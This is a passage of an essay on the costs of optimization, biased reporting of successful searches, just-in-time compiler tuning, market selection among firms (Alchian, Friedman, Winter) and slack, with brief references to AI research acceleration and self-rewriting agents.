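The same article includes a curve of Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any training in reasoning. Such curves could help test nostalgebraist's explanation, because a speedup that came only from reasoning training would not appear in them. They can't replace a record of the resources the research used.

Davidson has become moderately more confident that automated research would accelerate, but says it "could go either way". He expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even if it never accelerates after that.

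### The searches that nobody reports

A run of profitable improvements doesn't show how many more there are. The house seller's first three hours of study brought in far more than they cost, but a fourth would have left her worse off. Her returns fell steadily, which gave some warning. Returns can also fall suddenly, as they would have for an engineer who had just sped up that Gemini kernel and then tried to speed it up by another 5%.

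Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic had no observed bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns. This is some evidence that the next few searches will be worthwhile, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. We can infer little from it about what happens after several more doublings.

Published cases also make the average search look better than it is. Suppose twenty teams each spend $50,000 looking for a better training method, and only one finds an improvement, worth $400,000, and publishes it. A reader of the paper sees a return of eight times the cost, but the teams together spent $1 million to gain $400,000. A reader who applies the break-even rule to the published case alone is taking p to be 1 when it was 1 in 20.

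The bias is probably strongest for the kinds of change that AI systems now make best. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that agents have so far succeeded on narrow tasks with easily verified results. People choose such tasks for a system like AlphaEvolve because it can't run without an automatic test. A 20% saving on kernels is therefore a poor guide to what the same effort would achieve on a question with no such test.

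Stockfish is an exception because its developers publicly record the changes they test, including the many that fail. Researchers could therefore include the unsuccessful work when they estimated r. Their estimate was below 1, and the developers still find improvements worth making.

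## Which parts stay unoptimized, and does competition remove them?

Small improvements to Stockfish are still worth finding because the program plays an enormous number of games. Most parts of most agents get far less use. An agent that applies the break-even rule to itself will leave a part alone if it seldom uses the part, if the part hardly affects the result, or if a better version is too hard to find. Conlisk gives the example of a $20 bill hidden in one of hundreds of cracks in a sidewalk. A walker could find it only by reasoning through a complex pattern of clues, so the walker may do best to keep going even though the money is there.

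### Slow code that isn't worth speeding up

Some software makes this kind of decision continually. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a chip can carry out, and a compiler that spends more time on the translation produces faster code. A just-in-time compiler translates the program while it is running, so the time spent making the code faster counts against the time the faster code saves.

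Jalapeño, a research system from IBM for running programs in the Java language, decides how much trouble to take over each method, a piece of a program that does one job. It later became Jikes RVM. The system first translates every method with a quick compiler that produces slow code. It can then recompile a method at one of several levels of optimization. According to Jikes RVM's *Adaptive Optimization System*, a chapter of the user guide, it picks the level j that minimizes:

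C(j) + T(j)

C(j) is the time needed to recompile the method at level j, and T(j) is the time the program will spend running the method afterward. Keeping the present code makes C zero. The developers measured beforehand how compiling time grows with a method's length and how much each level speeds code up. Nobody can measure the program's remaining running time in advance, so the system assumes that it equals the running time so far and will be divided among the methods in the same proportions.

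Suppose, using invented numbers, that a light recompilation takes 0.1 seconds and makes a method four times as fast, while a heavy one takes 1 second and makes it six times as fast. The table shows the expected total time in seconds for three methods.

| Time used so far | Leave it alone | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 20 | 5.10 | 4.33 |

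The system leaves the first method alone and recompiles the second lightly and the third heavily. If only the light option existed, the system would recompile a method once that method had used 0.133 seconds, because three quarters of 0.133 is 0.1.

The assumption about the future is crude, but it can't do much harm here. If the program ends just after the system recompiles a method, the system has wasted 0.1 seconds. If the program runs for years, the system should have recompiled at the start, and waiting has lost it three quarters of 0.133 seconds, or 0.1 seconds again. So without any forecast, the system never does more than 0.1 seconds worse than one that knew the future.

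The metalevel also has to be quick. Jikes RVM periodically samples which method is running, and it reconsiders only the methods in the latest batch of samples. For any other method, the calculation would give the same answer as last time, because its inputs haven't changed. Arnold, Fink and colleagues reported in *Adaptive optimization in the Jalapeño JVM* (2000) that the first version already had low overhead, and the developers later cut it to about a hundredth. The running program also leaves the rule itself alone, and never checks whether programs tend to run for as long again as they already have.

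The parts left unoptimized can add up to a lot of running time. Suppose a program has 1,000 methods that each run for 0.1 seconds in total. Light recompilation would take 0.1 seconds per method and save only 0.075, so the system should leave them all slow. The program then spends 100 seconds on work that good code would do in 25. An observer could fairly call the extra 75 seconds waste, but removing it would take 100 seconds. The same recompilation would be worthwhile if the compiled code could be stored and reused in a second run.

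### Would rivals remove the waste?

Slow code can stay in a program indefinitely if the program has no competitors. Competition may prevent a firm from staying inefficient that long, and economists have argued for decades about how it affects firms that fail to optimize.

The economist Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that markets select firms by results, so profitable firms survive and loss-making ones disappear, whatever they were trying to do. He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where there will still be traffic later, even though the travellers didn't plan their routes.

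To survive, a firm has to make a profit, which requires doing better than its actual competitors, not better than an ideal one. Alchian notes that the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf." An inefficiency that every firm shares therefore puts none of them at a disadvantage, and it can last until someone finds a fix.

Milton Friedman went further in 1953. He allowed that a firm's behaviour may come from "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot", in a passage quoted in *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017). He argued that a firm prospers and expands if it happens to behave as a well-informed maximizer would, and otherwise tends to lose resources. Economists can therefore treat the surviving firms as if they maximized their returns. Friedman knew that this did not describe how anyone plans. He repeated in a footnote Alchian's view that uncertainty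 makes it impossible to maximize profits deliberately in advance, according to an Econlib article on Alchian's thesis.

Competition may not remove everything a cost-conscious firm leaves unoptimized. Friedman argued that it eventually removes either the waste or the firm. In his doctoral dissertation, Sidney Winter built simple models of an evolving industry and found that this conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned, as Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*. Hodgson (1994) remarks in *Optimisation and Evolution* that this critique is less well known than Friedman's essay.

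Competition can't spread better methods unless some firms try them. Winter (1971), in *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, proved a theorem about a competitive industry. Conlisk summarizes it as showing that, under strong conditions, only as-if optimizers may survive. The model grew out of Simon's idea of satisficing, in which a firm keeps its present method while profits are good enough. If every firm were satisfied, selection would have no new methods to choose among. Some firms therefore have to keep experimenting even when they have no pressing reason to, and these are the "innovating remnant" of the title.

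Winter's other difficulty, raised in 1975, was the regress. If no optimization can cover all of its own costs, then no firm can optimize everything, including its own deliberation, and a market can't select a firm that does. The survivors will be firms whose unexamined rules happened to suit the conditions. They may even be the firms that deliberate less, since survival can favour a cheap rule over a costly optimization, as Conlisk notes.

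### How a sensible decision can lose

So selection doesn't produce perfect firms. It can still punish a firm for a decision that was right when the firm made it.

Suppose an agent has an inefficiency that slows its growth, and that without it the agent would grow 3% faster every period. A search for the fix would use up a fifth of the agent's resources and has one chance in a hundred of succeeding. Over 100 periods the fix would make the agent 1.03¹⁰⁰, or about 19, times as large as it would otherwise be. If it searches, its expected size, compared with not searching, is:

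0.8 × (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 19.2) = 0.95

An agent that wants to be as large as possible after 100 periods, on average, should therefore leave the inefficiency alone.

Now suppose a rival of the same size comes across the fix while repairing something else. After 100 periods, the rival is 19 times as large as the agent. The agent's share of the market between them has fallen from half to about 5%, even though the agent made no mistake.

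Rivals can also get ahead of the agent by making a bad bet. Suppose a hundred rivals search and one succeeds. The winner ends up about 15 times as large as the agent, and the other 99 end up a fifth smaller than it. Together the hundred are worth 94.6 times as much as the agent, compared with 100 times if none had searched. An observer will notice the one success and easily overlook the failures, as happens with published research. Selection favors firms that become more efficient, whether or not their search was worth making.

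Alchian gives a similar warning about judging by survivors. He borrows an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if they left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would still be playing after a thousand years. We therefore can't infer much about a firm's methods from a century of success unless we know how many firms started.

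The agent's decision also depends heavily on how far ahead it plans. With the same figures, searching breaks even at about 110 periods. An agent that plans for 200 periods should search, because searching makes its expected size 3.7 times as large. Competition here seems to select partly against short planning horizons. But even this agent has a 99% chance of ending up a fifth smaller if it searches, so it might prefer to let others take that risk and then copy the winner.

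Copying changes the outcome a great deal. If the agent copies the fix without using any resources, 20 periods after its rival adopts it, the rival stays about 1.8 times as large instead of pulling further ahead. Both have then removed the inefficiency, though the agent never searched for the fix. It still has to notice that the rival has something worth copying, but that is much easier than finding the fix itself.

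### When selection is weak

Copying has limits, though. According to Alchian, firms imitate whatever successful firms seem to have in common, which is how he explains conventional markups and accounting ratios. They can easily copy the wrong feature, though sometimes a bad copy turns out to be an improvement. Much of a skilled team's knowledge is also tacit. Its members can't fully describe what they do, so a rival can watch them closely and still not learn the method.

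The figure of 19 also depends on the more efficient firm putting its whole gain into growth. If the owners spend the extra 3% on themselves, the firm grows no faster than before. Conlisk mentions an old model by the economist James Meade in which people who invest more efficiently need not get rich faster, because people differ in how much they save. He also quotes a later conclusion about asset markets, that "fit rules need not be rational", and rational rules need not be fit.

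Luck can hide a 3% advantage for a long time. Suppose each firm's growth also varies at random, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points per period. If two firms start at the same size, the less efficient one is larger about 37% of the time after ten periods and about 15% of the time after a hundred. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes models in which selection is even less reliable. In one, luck persists from period to period and is occasionally extreme, so the best results come mostly from luck and selection can work against the most skilled firms. In another, a weaker strategy that becomes established early often stays established.

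Selection also acts on whole firms, not on their separate parts. If a firm has the 3% inefficiency but is 5% better than its rivals at something else, it grows about 2% faster than they do, and after 100 periods it is seven times as large. The inefficiency is then more common in the industry than it was at the start. Biologists say such a trait hitchhikes on a favourable one.

Competition puts even less pressure on individuals than on firms. Conlisk notes that firms fail for lack of profits, but people seldom die of suboptimization. A wasteful shopper just has a lower standard of living. Conlisk also argues that people can keep a flawed rule and refuse to deal with swindlers, in reply to theorists who say that swindlers could exploit such people until their money runs out.

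If a firm has a persistent 3% advantage that it reinvests and its rivals can't copy, the advantage will probably make a difference eventually, provided conditions stay the same for long enough. Alchian doubted that conditions are usually that stable. When they keep changing, a firm can't properly compare one trial with the next, so trial and error determines whether it survives instead of helping it work towards the best method.

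### Slack

Even in stable conditions, step-by-step improvement can get stuck. Alchian compares it to a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. The grasshopper can climb to the top of its own rock, but it might have to go down first to reach the top of the mound. If anything that goes down gets eaten, the grasshopper will stay on its rock.

Scott Alexander tells a story with the same structure in *Studies On Slack*. On an imaginary planet, no animal has eyes. An eye needs three parts, which have to evolve one after another, and each part makes the animal eat 1% more. A complete eye would be a huge advantage, but one or two parts are useless. Eyes can evolve only where competition is mild enough for animals with an incomplete eye to survive until the next part appears.

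Suppose that eating 1% more makes a lineage shrink by 1% per generation relative to its rivals. After 100 generations it has fallen to 37% of its original share, and after 1,000 generations to 0.004%. If the next mutation usually takes thousands of generations to appear, fierce competition will keep animals blind. Here competition preserves the inefficiency by removing the spare resources that a lineage would need to reach a better design.

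In an earlier essay, Zvi Mowshowitz defines slack as the absence of binding constraints on behaviour. People with slack can absorb a mistake, turn down a bad trade, plan for the long term, keep to their principles, or do something purely for enjoyment. He warns that they can easily lose it, because others tend to claim any surplus they can see. If people with free time are given extra work, for example, everyone soon is busy or looks busy.

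If optimizing everything takes too many resources, every agent will always have some unoptimized parts, and perhaps the things it values for their own sake can survive there. The compiler example shows that the premise is reasonable, but whether the hope is justified depends on which parts stay unoptimized.

Suppose a family firm loses 7% of its income through a delivery schedule too tangled for anyone to understand, and gives another 3% to the town's orchestra. The owners don't regard the gift as waste, so they would never cut it on the basis of their own break-even calculations. Then they face a competitor with an equally bad schedule that supports no orchestra and reinvests the 3%. If the owners have to cut something to keep up, they can end the gift with one letter, while fixing the schedule would take years. They will probably cut the gift first, even though it is the only part of the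 10% that anyone cared about, and the firm will still lose 7% to its schedule.

The effort of searching protects parts that are hard to find or hard to change, but not a deliberate gift, which is listed openly in the accounts and easy to cut. Something an agent values would be protected this way only if it were hard to separate from something useful. Conlisk cites work on how emotions and norms can help people economically. For instance, loyal people cooperate better, and people who can't help blushing when they lie find it easier to win trust. Honesty of that kind can survive competition because it is profitable. It can also survive because nobody knows how to remove it without losing the trust as well, but only until somebody works out how.

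Some slack also improves performance, so competition gives no one a reason to remove it. Suppose calls reach a repair crew at random and vary randomly in length. In the standard model of such a queue, the average wait is one and a half times the length of an average job when the crew is busy 60% of the time, nine times at 90%, and 19 times at 95%. A manager who filled all the crew's idle hours with other work would soon lose customers. The crew can spend those hours on things they value, such as playing cards or practising the violin, but only if they can stop at short notice when a call comes in.

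Finally, a part that is left alone can still be lost. Many animals that live in dark caves have lost their eyes. Biologists disagree about how much of this is due to selection against a useless organ, how much is a side effect of other changes, and how much is random drift, as mutations build up in an organ that selection no longer maintains. A neglected part of an agent that keeps rewriting itself could decay in a similar way. If each rewrite has a 2% chance of accidentally damaging the part, and nobody checks, the chance that it is still intact after 100 rewrites is about 13%. To keep it, the agent would have to inspect it regularly, which takes effort that a rival without such a part can use to grow.
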